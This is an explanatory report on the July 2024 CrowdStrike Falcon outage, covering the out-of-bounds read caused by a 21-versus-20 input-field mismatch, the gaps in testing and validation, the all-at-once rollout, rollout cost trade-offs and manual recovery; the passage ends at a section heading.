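# The July 2024 CrowdStrike Outage: How One Software Update Caused a Global Failure

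## The outage of 19 July 2024 and the software behind it

The CrowdStrike outage was a worldwide computer failure that began on Friday, 19 July 2024, when the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its security software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. They crashed, and many crashed again each time they started, which is known as a boot loop. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers without access to healthcare or banking. Some emergency call centers in the United States also stopped working. The cause was CrowdStrike's own mistake in a routine file, not an attack. The company sent out files of this kind ten or more times a day.

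According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes later. It was still the evening of 18 July on the west coast of the United States, so some accounts give that date. The fault could affect only Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of the Falcon software and were online during those 78 minutes.

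Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each one and delete the file by hand, but automated methods became available over the next few days. By 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release, about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

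CrowdStrike calculated the 99 percent figure by comparing the number of installations online with the number before the update. This number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the total was back near its usual level. But the total includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use could have been lower than 99 percent. A hospital or airline could also have had its computers back online without yet working normally.

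### How many computers the update affected

In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), a blog post of 20 July, Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. It said this was less than one percent of all Windows machines, which implies a worldwide total of more than 850 million. Microsoft did not explain how it made the estimate or give a margin of error.

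Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices was not limited to those that sent crash reports. In its 27 July 2024 post, *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, the company wrote that the devices that generated crash reports were a subset of the affected devices it had already announced. Microsoft only samples crash reports, and only from customers who choose to send them. Some press coverage soon treated the figure as too low. The technology site Slashdot reversed Microsoft's statement, reporting that the company had derived the figure solely from devices with crash reporting switched on and that the true number could be substantially higher.

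Microsoft may still have scaled the estimate up from crash reports, or it may have used some other record. Without knowing the method, nobody outside the company can tell how far off the estimate might be, or whether it is too high or too low. The post of 27 July gives no reason to think the estimate is too low.

### What Falcon does

Falcon is an endpoint detection and response product. An endpoint is a device on an organisation's network, such as a laptop, a server or a check-in terminal. In guidance for federal agencies, the White House (2021) described such software as combining continuous monitoring of endpoints with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities". The software records activity on a computer, such as which programs start and which files they change, compares it with patterns typical of an attack, and can respond when it finds a match.

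One part of the product runs on CrowdStrike's servers, in what the company calls its Security Cloud. The other part is the Falcon sensor, a program on each customer computer. The sensor sends observations to the cloud, and the cloud sends back new instructions on what to look for. The 19 July update carried instructions about named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another and which attackers sometimes abuse.

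The Falcon sensor crashed the whole computer when it misread a file, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program that misread a file would crash alone, and the user could reopen it.

Windows runs code in two modes. According to Microsoft's programming guide *User mode and kernel mode*, each ordinary application runs in user mode and has its own private region of memory. One application cannot alter another's data, and if an application crashes, the rest of the computer keeps running. All code in kernel mode shares one region of memory with the operating system, and when a kernel driver (a component that extends the operating system) crashes, Windows crashes too.

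Security companies accept this risk because a driver in the kernel can observe activity across the whole system and block a malicious program or file before it does harm. It is also harder to disable, which is useful because intruders who gain administrator rights on a computer usually try to disable its defenses first. A kernel driver can also be faster when there is a lot of network traffic to inspect.

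Some malware loads while the computer is starting up, before any ordinary application runs, and a security program that started later might never detect it. Windows therefore lets security drivers start before other third-party components and control which later drivers may load, according to Microsoft's *Early Launch Antimalware*. CrowdStrike registered one of its drivers for this early start. When the security software itself is faulty, starting early can make it harder to fix, because the faulty component may run again before anyone can send the computer a repair.

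Microsoft and CrowdStrike disagree about how much of a security product has to run in the kernel. Microsoft argued after the outage that a vendor can keep a minimal part there to collect data and enforce decisions, and do everything else in user mode, including reading new content. If Falcon had read its rules in user mode, the same mistake would presumably have stopped the sensor but left Windows running. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript of a September 2024 hearing, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers testified that securing Windows without kernel access would be very difficult. When pressed on whether it was possible at all, Meyers said the kernel was the most effective place for security software under the current design of Windows, and the industry standard.

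Neither company was neutral, since Microsoft sells a competing security product and CrowdStrike was defending its own design. But they disagree less than it seems. Microsoft accepts that Meyers's reasons, which are visibility, blocking and resistance to tampering, are reasons to use the kernel. Those reasons do not show whether the sensor also had to interpret its rules in the kernel, the step at which the crash occurred.

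### New software and new rules

CrowdStrike changes what is on a customer's computer in two ways, and only one of them was involved on 19 July.

The first is a new version of the sensor, which contains new program code and comes out relatively rarely. CrowdStrike said it ran automated and manual tests on each new version, used it inside the company, released it to early adopters, and then released it to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind the latest on any of their computers.

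The second is what the company calls Rapid Response Content, which consists of new detection rules for a sensor that is already installed. Similarly, the maker of an email program may publish a new version twice a year but update the list of blocked senders every hour. CrowdStrike sends the rules in numbered files, and the faulty one was Channel File 291. Attackers change their methods quickly, and Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike issued 10 to 12 such updates a day. Each went to all customers in one session.

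CrowdStrike stressed in both of its reports that this content is configuration data, not code. The distinction is accurate and partly explains the outage. Because the company classed the rules as data, it did not release them gradually, as it did with code. But the sensor's code reads the data and acts on it, and data that the code cannot handle can crash a computer just as bad code can. In this case, a rule referred to a 21st input value when the sensor supplied only 20. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind were not protected if that version was 7.11 or later, because that choice did not apply to the rules. Meyers said that CrowdStrike has since begun to treat the rules as code.

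### Automatic, but not an AI failure

Falcon is autonomous in a limited sense. It updates itself, and in July 2024 a customer's staff did not approve each new set of rules and could not postpone one. When activity on a computer matches a rule, the sensor can also block it immediately, without human approval. This is normal for such products, which IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes as containing threats "often without human intervention". A defense that needed human approval for every step would be too slow against an attack that spreads in minutes.

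CrowdStrike's engineers write the detection rules for Falcon, and each customer chooses whether the sensor only reports a match or also blocks it.

CrowdStrike markets Falcon as an AI-powered platform, and the sensor includes machine-learning models trained on examples to distinguish harmful activity from harmless. CrowdStrike delivers those models in new versions of the sensor. It sent the rules that failed separately, and described them as "separate and distinct from CrowdStrike's on-sensor AI prevention and detection capabilities". Engineers write these rules as patterns, which the sensor compares with events on the computer.

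This is CrowdStrike's own account of its product, and outside evidence supports part of it. Microsoft examined the crash reports and found that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read memory outside the area it was allowed to use, a well-known kind of programming error. Microsoft also found that the computer had opened Channel File 291. It did not trace how the file led to the bad read, so CrowdStrike's word remains the main evidence that the rules are separate from the AI models.

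Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, asked Meyers whether an AI or an individual had decided to send the update. Meyers replied that AI was not responsible and that the release was part of a standard process. The official transcript has a garbled word at this point, but an account on Rep. Morgan Luttrell's website matches it in substance. Meyers did not say who, if anyone, had looked at this update before it went out.

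### Correlated failure, response time and recovery capacity

Organisations plan for a crash on one computer, but on 19 July many systems failed together because they shared a cause. This is called correlated failure. Suppose a hospital keeps two servers for its patient records, so that one can take over from the other, and each breaks down on one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, both servers will be down on the same day about once in a million days. If every breakdown comes from a program that both servers run, both will be down one day in a thousand, and the second server gives no protection. Falcon was a shared program of this kind, both within single organisations and across thousands of them.

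Response time is the time from the start of a fault until it stops spreading. Here it was 78 minutes, from the file's release to its withdrawal. A shorter response time means fewer computers receive the fault, but it does not help those already affected.

For those, recovery capacity matters most, meaning the people, tools, access and fallback procedures available to restore service after a failure. Repairing the computers took far longer than withdrawing the update. About 200 times as much time passed between the release and CrowdStrike's 99 percent figure as between the release and the withdrawal, though many customers were back within hours and the total may have reached that level somewhat before the company reported it. Mike Ezell, who represents a largely rural part of Mississippi, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that in such places it could have taken days just to find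 the right technician and get them to the computers. An office with a technician on site could start the same repair that morning.

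## How a mismatch of one input field crashed Windows

The defect was on customers' computers for almost five months before it crashed any of them. It arrived on 28 February 2024 with version 7.11 of the Falcon sensor, which introduced a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes. To describe these attacks, CrowdStrike's programmers wrote a template, a fixed list of fields that describe one event on a computer. Engineers create a detection rule by filling in each field of the template with either a pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything.

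Two parts of the product had to agree on the number of input fields. A definitions file listed 21, but the sensor code that collected each event's values and passed them on for comparison supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis does not explain how the counts came to differ.

The sensor's Content Interpreter compares values with rules. Until July, every named-pipe rule had a wildcard in field 21, so the interpreter did not have to look up a value for that field. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two new rules in Channel File 291, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the interpreter tried to fetch a 21st value from a list of 20, and the computer crashed. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the error was like trying to move a chess piece to a square that is not on the board.

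The update contained 21 patterns, but the sensor had only 20 values to compare them with. CrowdStrike's shorter accounts seem to contradict each other about which side had too many fields, but both are correct. The *Executive Summary* (2024) says the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. The *Tech Analysis* (2024), a blog post from the following day, describes code that looked for a 21st value when it had only 20.

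### A small version of the fault

Suppose a template has four fields, but the code supplies only three values. The program report.exe opens a pipe named "sales" for a user named Maria. The sensor stores these three names in memory and puts their addresses in a list, called an array. The memory directly after the third address in the array holds unrelated data.

| | Field 1: program | Field 2: pipe | Field 3: user | Field 4: no value supplied | Result |
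|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | wildcard | "sales" | wildcard | wildcard | Match, no crash |
| Rule B | wildcard | "sales" | wildcard | "remote" | Crash |

For rule A, the interpreter looks up the second value, finds "sales" and reports a match. It never looks for a fourth value, so rule A could run on millions of computers for years without trouble.

For rule B, the interpreter also has to compare the fourth value with "remote". It reads whatever data is in the fourth position, which is past the end of the array. Every entry in the array is an address, so the interpreter treats this data as an address and tries to read text from there. The computer crashes if no memory exists at that address, unlike when the data happens to form a usable address and the interpreter only compares the wrong text.

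### Inside the crash

In the real sensor, the array held 20 addresses, each pointing to a small record of one input's length and location. In the crash that CrowdStrike published, the first input's record came directly after the array, so the interpreter read the record's first bytes as a 21st address. Those bytes appear to be the first input's length, 106, combined with some leftover data. They formed an address where there was no memory. The crash that Microsoft examined involved a false address of the same form, with 116 in place of 106.

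Before using the address, the driver checked only whether it was zero, the usual sign of an empty entry. It did not compare the requested position with the length of the array. That comparison, called a bounds check, could have let the sensor refuse to read the 21st entry and keep running.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike wrote that it had designed the interpreter to handle faulty content gracefully, but that the interpreter could not handle this error. Programmers can often set up a fallback procedure that runs when a piece of code causes an error. According to the error description in the crash record, this method cannot protect against this kind of invalid address in kernel memory.

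*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) blames the outage on poor validation of inputs and rules, the missing bounds check, and inadequate testing of updates that affect the kernel. It also notes that reading past the end of an array was the sixth most common software weakness of 2024 in the catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

### Whether an attacker could have used the flaw

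Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, argued that an attacker could exploit this flaw to run their own programs in the kernel and so take over the whole computer. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Dismisses Claims of Exploitability in Falcon Sensor Bug* reported that Qihoo 360 described the sensor's rule engine as Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle perform any computation. The company said that an attacker with the right technique could use the engine to gain control of kernel memory. It compared this to Duqu, malware that had exploited the part of Windows that processes fonts.

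CrowdStrike replied that the flaw caused the sensor to read from the wrong place in memory but did not allow anyone to write there. Even if an attacker controlled the value the sensor read, the sensor would only compare it, as text, with a pattern. CrowdStrike's analysts followed the code from that point and found no step that could damage memory or redirect the program. They also rejected the comparison with a general-purpose computer, because the rule engine performs a fixed sequence of comparisons and cannot do general arithmetic, reserve new memory or change its own instructions.

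An attacker would also have had to get a malicious rule file onto the computer. The sensor accepts files only from a server that proves its identity with a particular certificate, and it checks each file against a cryptographic fingerprint. It stores the file in a folder only an administrator can change.

CrowdStrike's security team and two outside security companies concluded that an attacker could not use the flaw to run code. CrowdStrike hired the outside companies and did not name them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a published independent review. But CrowdStrike explains specifically what happens to the value after the sensor reads it, and the statements that SecurityWeek quoted from Qihoo 360 do not include a working attack. Microsoft's analysis of the crash also confirms that the error was a read, though it does not address what an attacker could have done with it.

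### How the fault passed each check

CrowdStrike could first have found the mismatch when its tools turned the source code for version 7.11 into a finished program. The tools did not compare the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of values the code supplied. This was probably the easiest point at which to catch the mistake, because the comparison needs neither a rule nor a test computer. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the missing check on the day of the outage.

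CrowdStrike had tested the template before its release, by hand and automatically, on every supported version of Windows. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases chosen to represent how the template would work in practice. They checked that the right data reached the rules and that alerts appeared when they should. But the staff who prepared the test rules put a wildcard in field 21 of every one, so no case required the 21st value, whichever version of Windows it ran on.

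Microsoft's certification program for drivers, Windows Hardware Quality Labs, was another check. According to Microsoft, its tests include automated code analysis and fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or malformed input to see whether it fails. CrowdStrike had each new version of the sensor certified with the channel files that were current at the time, but new rules did not need a new certificate. Version 7.11 was already out when the first named-pipe rule went to customers, and no such rule used field 21 until 19 July. Certification therefore did not test version 7.11 or any later version with the kind of rule that caused the crash.

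Fuzzing the rules might have exposed the missing bounds check. CrowdStrike fuzzed the sensor in its own tests, but it mentions fuzzing this template only among the repairs it made after the outage.

On 5 March 2024 CrowdStrike stress-tested the template on a variety of operating systems and workloads, partly to measure how much it would slow a computer down and how many events it would generate. The test rule matched any value in the template's fields, so that every event would produce a match and create a heavy load. But the sensor does not need to look up the value in field 21 when a rule accepts any value there, so the test could not trigger the fault.

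The first real rule went to customers the same day, and three more followed between 8 and 24 April. All four worked as intended and had a wildcard in field 21.

The last check before release was the Content Validator, a CrowdStrike program that inspects new rules without running them in a sensor. It compared the two rules of 19 July with the definitions file. The file listed 21 fields, so the validator allowed a pattern in field 21 and approved both rules. The comparison was accurate, but the file described the sensor incorrectly. CrowdStrike describes the mistaken approval as a logic error in the validator.

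At the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing, Representative Carlos Gimenez asked whether someone had gone outside CrowdStrike's procedures. Meyers said that staff had followed the process and that the problem was in the validator. His account makes one person's carelessness a less likely explanation for the outage, because the same procedure would have approved the same rule at any other time.

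### Why the checks were not independent

Once the counts differed and the bounds check was missing, the first rule with a specific pattern in field 21 was going to cause crashes whenever CrowdStrike sent it. No further bad luck was necessary, although Meyers also called the outage "a perfect storm", which suggests that several unlikely failures coincided.

The checks all missed the fault because they shared gaps. The 12 test cases, the stress test and the four earlier rules all had a wildcard in field 21. Certification relied on channel files that either had the same wildcard or contained no named-pipe rules. The validator relied on the false definition, and so did the program engineers used to write the rules, because it took its list of fields from the same definitions file. An engineer using that program would presumably have seen a 21st field and had no reason to think the sensor could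 not supply it.

A single test with a specific pattern in field 21 would have exposed the mismatch, which no number of tests with the same wildcard could have done.

Using different people and different software does not always solve this problem. Bernardi and colleagues describe the loss of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform whose concrete base collapsed and sank during a test in 1991, at a cost of about $700 million. Its designers had calculated the stresses with a computer model that divided the structure into small pieces. The pieces were too large in one critical part, so the designers underestimated the forces in its walls by 45 percent. A separate team checked the design with another program but also used pieces too large to reveal the weakness.

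### What past success showed

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the rules on 19 July: its tests before the first release in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier named-pipe rules.

The four earlier rules had run on a large number of computers, which was good evidence that they were safe on many kinds of hardware. But none of them used field 21, so they provided no evidence about whether using it was safe. Four rules would also be a small sample even if they had been typical. If half of all new rules caused a crash, four in a row would still run without crashing one time in 16.

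CrowdStrike trusted the validator because of its much longer record. Meyers testified that the validator had been in use for over a decade and that, to Meyers's knowledge, this problem had never appeared before. But the validator worked properly only if the definitions were correct, and apparently they nearly always were. When CrowdStrike checked its other templates after the outage, it found none that supplied the wrong number of inputs. The record therefore came largely, and perhaps entirely, from templates without this flaw, so it gave CrowdStrike little reason to think the validator would catch a bad rule when the definition was wrong.

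A failure at Google in mid-2025 followed a similar pattern. According to Bernardi and colleagues, Google released new code for its cloud service one region at a time. The code contained a memory error, but the gradual release did not reveal it because the faulty part did not run until someone made a particular kind of policy change. When that change came, it caused an outage around the world.

### Whether one test computer would have caught the fault

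Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In its complaint, Delta (2024) argued that if CrowdStrike had tested the update on "even one computer", that computer would have crashed. The technology site The Stack had made a similar criticism in July, pointing out that CrowdStrike relied on the validator to approve such updates and did not test them on actual computers.

Insurance Journal reported that CrowdStrike, responding to the lawsuit in general, said Delta's claims rested on misinformation and showed "a lack of understanding of how modern cybersecurity works". CrowdStrike's own statements largely support Delta on the value of a test. The root cause analysis concludes that the company should test new rules in the interpreter as well as in the validator. Meyers told Congress that the process had been "reliant on validators". Asked what would happen if a similar fault occurred, he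 said that CrowdStrike would now detect it internally before any customer received the update.

The way the fault worked also supports Delta. To trigger the fault, a test computer would have needed version 7.11 or later of the sensor and some named-pipe activity, and neither was unusual. A test on one computer could have missed the fault if the false address happened to be usable. But an estimated 8.5 million computers were affected, so crashes were clearly common, and a test on a handful of computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

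One rule was enough to cause the crash. To catch the problem, CrowdStrike needed to run that rule in a working sensor, which the validator did not do. The company did not need to test the rule in combination with others, although Representative Morgan Luttrell suggested at the hearing that its mistake was testing rules individually and not together.

No court has decided whether leaving out such a test was gross negligence. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue that claim and cited the argument about one computer, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge did not rule on whether Delta's allegations were true. The case still had no trial date in early 2026, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

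## How the update reached millions of computers before it was withdrawn

Version 7.11 of the sensor, which contained the flaw, had reached customers gradually, but CrowdStrike sent the rule that triggered the flaw to all of them at once. If it had sent the rule to a small group first, the same mistake would probably have crashed thousands of computers instead of millions.

### Two ways to deliver a change

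CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could keep some of their computers one or two versions behind. An airline, for example, could run the newest version on a few office laptops and an older one on its check-in terminals. If the new version made computers crash, the terminals would keep working.

But the airline's laptops and terminals would all have received Channel File 291 in the same session. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2024) called the update "unskippable" and complained that CrowdStrike had ignored customers' choice to delay updates. That choice had never covered detection rules, though a customer who made it to avoid being among the first to get an update could easily have thought it did. The commenter also saw some logic in the design, because protection against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, is of little use if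 it arrives late.

Staged rollout was already common for program code. Gergely gives an example in *The biggest-ever global outage*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. A company releases a change to 10 percent of its users in New Zealand, then to the whole country, then to 10, 25, 50 and finally 100 percent of users worldwide, checking for problems at each step. Engineers often call a small first release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

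It is less clear how common gradual release was for detection rules. Warren, in *Inside the 78 minutes that took down millions of Windows machines*, called gradual release fairly standard practice. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that treating detection rules as code was probably not yet an industry standard. Both may be right, since Warren was writing about software updates in general.

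Updates sent to many computers at once had caused failures before. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the same hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun to release updates incrementally. An article published by USENIX, an association of computer systems engineers and researchers, compares the CrowdStrike outage with one at the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023, when an automatic update went out worldwide within a short time and disabled much of the company. Datadog had apparently left that update channel on by mistake, whereas CrowdStrike sent its rules immediately by design.

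### The 78 minutes

When CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, it was early afternoon in Sydney, mid-morning in Delhi, just after five in London and just after midnight in New York. Offices in Australia and much of Asia were open, which fits Tom's Guide's (2024) report that Australian companies noticed the problem first, when banks and broadcasters could not start their Windows computers.

The file was only about 40 kilobytes, so it downloaded almost instantly. Because ordinary programs often use named pipes, most computers probably crashed soon after they received it.

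CrowdStrike's blog post *Technical Details* (20 July 2024) and the company's preliminary review both give the times of release and withdrawal. Neither gives the time when a customer first reported a problem, when CrowdStrike's own monitoring first showed one, or when its engineers found the cause.

Complaints on Downdetector, a website where people report service failures, first spiked at around 04:30 UTC, 21 minutes after the release, according to a blog post by Coralogix, which sells monitoring software. This is the closest available time for the first reports, but it is weak evidence. The same post puts the CrowdStrike chief executive's acknowledgement of the incident about five hours later than other accounts do, so its times may be unreliable. Microsoft's Azure cloud service had also had an unrelated outage the previous day, which may have caused some of the complaints.

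The Stack reproduced an early CrowdStrike advisory that users had shared on Reddit. In it, CrowdStrike reported widespread crashes "occurring on multiple sensor versions" and said it was investigating. A fault in a new version of the sensor would mainly have affected computers running that version, so crashes across several versions suggested that the cause was something all the computers had just received. CrowdStrike also said that its engineers had identified "a content deployment" as related to the crashes and had reverted it.

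Tom's Guide dates a support note with this news to 05:20 UTC, 71 minutes after the release but seven minutes before CrowdStrike's official withdrawal time. Perhaps the engineers had ordered the withdrawal by 05:20 and it took effect at 05:27. If the times from Coralogix and Tom's Guide are roughly right, people were complaining for about 50 minutes before CrowdStrike announced that it had found the cause.

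With an early warning, some customers could have disconnected healthy computers from the internet until CrowdStrike withdrew the file. But customers had to log in to CrowdStrike's support platform to read its advisory, according to *Widespread Windows Crashes Due to Crowdstrike Updates* (Ullrich, 2024). Many administrators learned about the problem from one another on Reddit instead.

### Why withdrawal could not reach crashed computers

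CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rule by publishing a corrected version of Channel File 291, which each sensor then had to download. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout the 78 minutes received only the corrected version and never crashed. The corrected version could also have saved computers that had received the faulty file but had not yet crashed, though there were probably few of these.

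A computer that had already crashed still had the faulty file on its disk. When it restarted, the sensor read the file again, often before the computer could connect to the network and download the corrected one. Warren reported that some administrators restarted their computers repeatedly until the computers downloaded the corrected file before crashing again. Many other computers needed repair by hand.

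Companies that run websites rarely have this problem. When they reverse a faulty change on their own servers, the site usually works again for everyone, because the change was never on the users' computers.

### How many computers an earlier stop would have spared

A simple formula gives the number of computers that a faulty update crashes:

computers hit = computers exposed × share reached before the stop

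Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million can serve as the number of exposed computers, meaning those that would receive the file and crash if nobody stopped it. If the file spread evenly over the 78 minutes, it reached about 109,000 of these computers a minute. At that rate, if CrowdStrike had stopped the file after 10 minutes, it would have reached about 1.1 million computers, or 13 percent. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one percent of the computers and gone no further, at most 85,000 would have crashed.

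The file probably spread unevenly. Many computers were already online when CrowdStrike released it, so most of the crashes may have come in the first few minutes. Others would have come online later, as people started work. The table compares an even spread with one in which the file reached 80 percent of the computers in the first 10 minutes and the rest at a steady rate after that.

| When the file stops spreading | Computers hit, even spread | Computers hit, 80 percent in first 10 minutes |
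|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 1.1 million | 6.8 million |
| After 30 minutes | 3.3 million | 7.3 million |
| After 78 minutes | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| After a first group of one percent | 85,000 | 85,000 |

A faster response would have helped much less if the file spread quickly at the start. Even if engineers had found the cause and stopped the file after 10 minutes, which would have been very fast, 6.8 million computers could still have crashed. Sending a file to a small group first limits the damage however fast it spreads, as long as the company notices the crashes before sending it to anyone else.

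If CrowdStrike had first released the update to 1 percent of computers, it would very likely have noticed the fault. According to the USENIX article, severe faults are generally visible within minutes of a gradual release, while subtle ones can take several hours to show. Sensors regularly report to CrowdStrike's cloud, and it would have been obvious if tens of thousands had stopped at once. Engineers would also have suspected the new rule immediately, because computers with it would have been crashing while the other 99 percent ran normally.

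A first group of one percent of all Windows computers running Falcon could have been larger than 85,000. Microsoft's estimate covers only the computers affected before CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and more would have come online as the working day began in Europe and the Americas. But CrowdStrike could also have started with a much smaller group, such as its own staff.

### Faults that a staged rollout can miss

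Version 7.11 had gone through a staged rollout, which did not reveal the flaw because no rule used field 21 until July. Keeping the new version with early adopters for another month would not have helped. Staging gives no protection against a fault that appears only after a rollout is complete, because the new version has already reached every computer it was meant for.

A first group can also be too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a new rule crashes one computer in 100,000. A first group of 85,000 would have a 43 percent chance of no crashes, and a single crash would look like an ordinary one. If the company then sent the rule to 8.5 million computers, about 85 would crash. This would do little harm if the computers were scattered around the world, but it could be serious if they were all the same type of server in one region's ambulance service.

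The first group may also differ from the computers that come later. Gergely quotes an anonymous engineer at a civic technology lab, who wrote that a CrowdStrike update crashed all of the lab's Linux servers at once in April 2024, a week after a routine update to Debian, the lab's version of Linux. According to the engineer, CrowdStrike later found that its tests had not covered that version of Debian, although the company officially supported it. If this single account is accurate, a first group without that version could have run the same CrowdStrike software indefinitely without crashing.

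Companies can reduce these risks by releasing an update to several groups in turn, with time to find faults before each new group receives it. Marc-Antoine Ruel, a former engineer on Google's Chrome browser, told Gergely that Chrome had separate releases for four successively larger groups of users. The second group sometimes received versions that did not work at all, and the third found subtler faults. Ruel credits this system with 126 stable releases.

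The fault of 19 July was much easier to catch than these, and almost any first group of Windows computers would have revealed it.

### What waiting would cost

CrowdStrike had a reason to send rules quickly. Meyers testified that threats sometimes change "minute by minute" and that customers who choose to wait for new rules risk not having the latest protection. When CrowdStrike detects a new kind of attack on one customer, it can use what it learns to protect the others, which Meyers's written statement compares to community immunity in public health. Sending a rule sooner leaves fewer customers exposed to the same method of attack.

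CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in promoting speed, so independent evidence is more useful here. Nurse (2025), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, cites research finding that attackers exploited 25 percent of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day they became public. Nurse also describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers and demanded payment. At least 45 hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service could not use their IT systems. Government auditors concluded that basic security practice, including installing updates, could have prevented the attack or reduced its effects.

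These examples concern patches, which repair flaws in programs. Detection rules only help security software recognize an attack, but they can be more urgent because a company can often write one before a patch exists. Nurse describes how the criminal group REvil reportedly exploited a flaw in software from the company Kaseya while Kaseya was still working on the patch. Customers could not yet remove the flaw by updating, so a rule that recognized the attack could have been valuable.

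But the time pressure Nurse describes is mostly a matter of days. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations patch internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if attackers can already exploit the flaw. A first stage of 10 minutes or even an hour is short compared with 48 hours. A computer waiting for one new rule also still has its earlier rules and the sensor's machine-learning models, so it is unprotected only against attacks that they would miss and the new rule would stop.

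### Comparing the two costs

Whether a first stage is worthwhile depends on two expected costs, meaning the average costs over many updates:

cost of immediate release = chance of a serious fault × computers reached before the stop × cost per crash

cost of waiting = hours of delay × computers waiting × hourly chance per computer of an attack that only the new rule would stop × cost per attack

CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 updates a day for a decade, or about 40,000 in total, and Meyers knew of no earlier case of this problem. That suggests a roughly one in 40,000 chance that an update has a serious fault, although an estimate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. For an update released to everyone at once, multiplying that chance by 8.5 million computers gives an average of about 210 crashes, but nearly all updates would cause none and a rare faulty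 one would cause millions.

Suppose CrowdStrike instead ran each new rule on a small group of computers for an hour before sending it to the rest, and that this always revealed a serious fault. If an attack did as much harm as a crash, the delay would be worthwhile unless attackers broke into more than about 210 of the waiting computers in that hour using methods that only the new rule would stop. But a successful attack can do far more harm than a crash, because an intruder may steal data or lock an organisation's whole network. If an attack did 100 times as much harm, two or three such attacks in the hour would outweigh the benefit.

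The hourly chance of such an attack is not public and must vary greatly from rule to rule. CrowdStrike could estimate an upper limit from its records by counting how many attacks each new rule catches in its first hour. The USENIX article asks whether CrowdStrike's staff had targets for how fast they released rules, and whether any of them had ever argued for releasing rules more gradually. If the company measured its speed but not how much that speed helped, it could not have known whether sending every rule immediately was worth the risk.

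CrowdStrike's descriptions of the 19 July rules do not make clear how urgent the rules were. According to its blog post of 20 July, the update targeted newly observed named pipes that common attack toolkits were using to control computers. Four days later, CrowdStrike wrote in its preliminary review that the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The two descriptions are compatible, since a rule can collect data about a method that attackers have just begun to use. But if the rules only collected data, delaying them by an hour would have done customers very little harm.

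A first stage of 10 minutes would probably have been long enough to reveal crashes like those of 19 July, and would delay the rest of the rollout much less than a stage of an hour. Several hours might reveal subtler faults, but such a delay would be hard to justify for a rule against an attack already under way.

The comparison so far also assumes that every crash does the same harm, but each crash does more harm when many happen at once. An average of 210 crashes per update would be manageable if they happened at that rate, a few at a time in different organisations. When 8.5 million computers crash within 78 minutes, there are too few technicians to repair them all, and the backup computers may have crashed as well. The average therefore understates the harm from immediate release, which strengthens the case for at least a short first stage. A fast-spreading attack such as WannaCry can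 also disable many organisations at once, so immediate release could still be better for the most urgent rules.

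## Why the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand

Companies usually repair their computers over the network. *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike's outage so devastating* (Goldman, 2024) describes a New York law firm that uses more than 30 security tools. When an update to one of them causes trouble, the vendor normally supplies a fix, and the firm can send it to thousands of computers the same day. The firm's security chief said that this time someone had to walk over to every computer.

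### The boot loop

A remote fix needs a working program on the computer to receive it, and the sensor crashed Windows before most such programs could start. Remote management programs usually run as services, which are programs that run in the background. Windows gives each driver and service a start value. According to Microsoft, a driver with the value 1 loads while the kernel is still starting up. Ordinary services cannot have a value below 2, and those with the value 2 start later.

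Microsoft found in its analysis of the crash reports that the CrowdStrike driver that crashed had a start value of 1. The driver therefore loaded before any remote management service every time the computer started.

Each restart loaded the same driver and the same faulty file, so Windows crashed again. After several failed starts, a computer might show a recovery screen, but someone had to be at the keyboard to choose an option.

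Repeated restarts sometimes gave the sensor time to download the corrected file, probably because the crash did not always come at the same moment. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable first, because a wired connection starts much faster than Wi-Fi. 404 Media's *To fix CrowdStrike blue screen of death simply reboot 15 straight times* quoted a Microsoft notice saying that some customers had needed as many as 15 restarts. On 19 July a staff member at Southern Utah University wrote in *CrowdStrike Causing BSOD* (2024), a thread on a mailing list for Utah colleges, that restarts alone had fixed many of the university's systems; the rest needed the manual repair.

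### The repair, step by step

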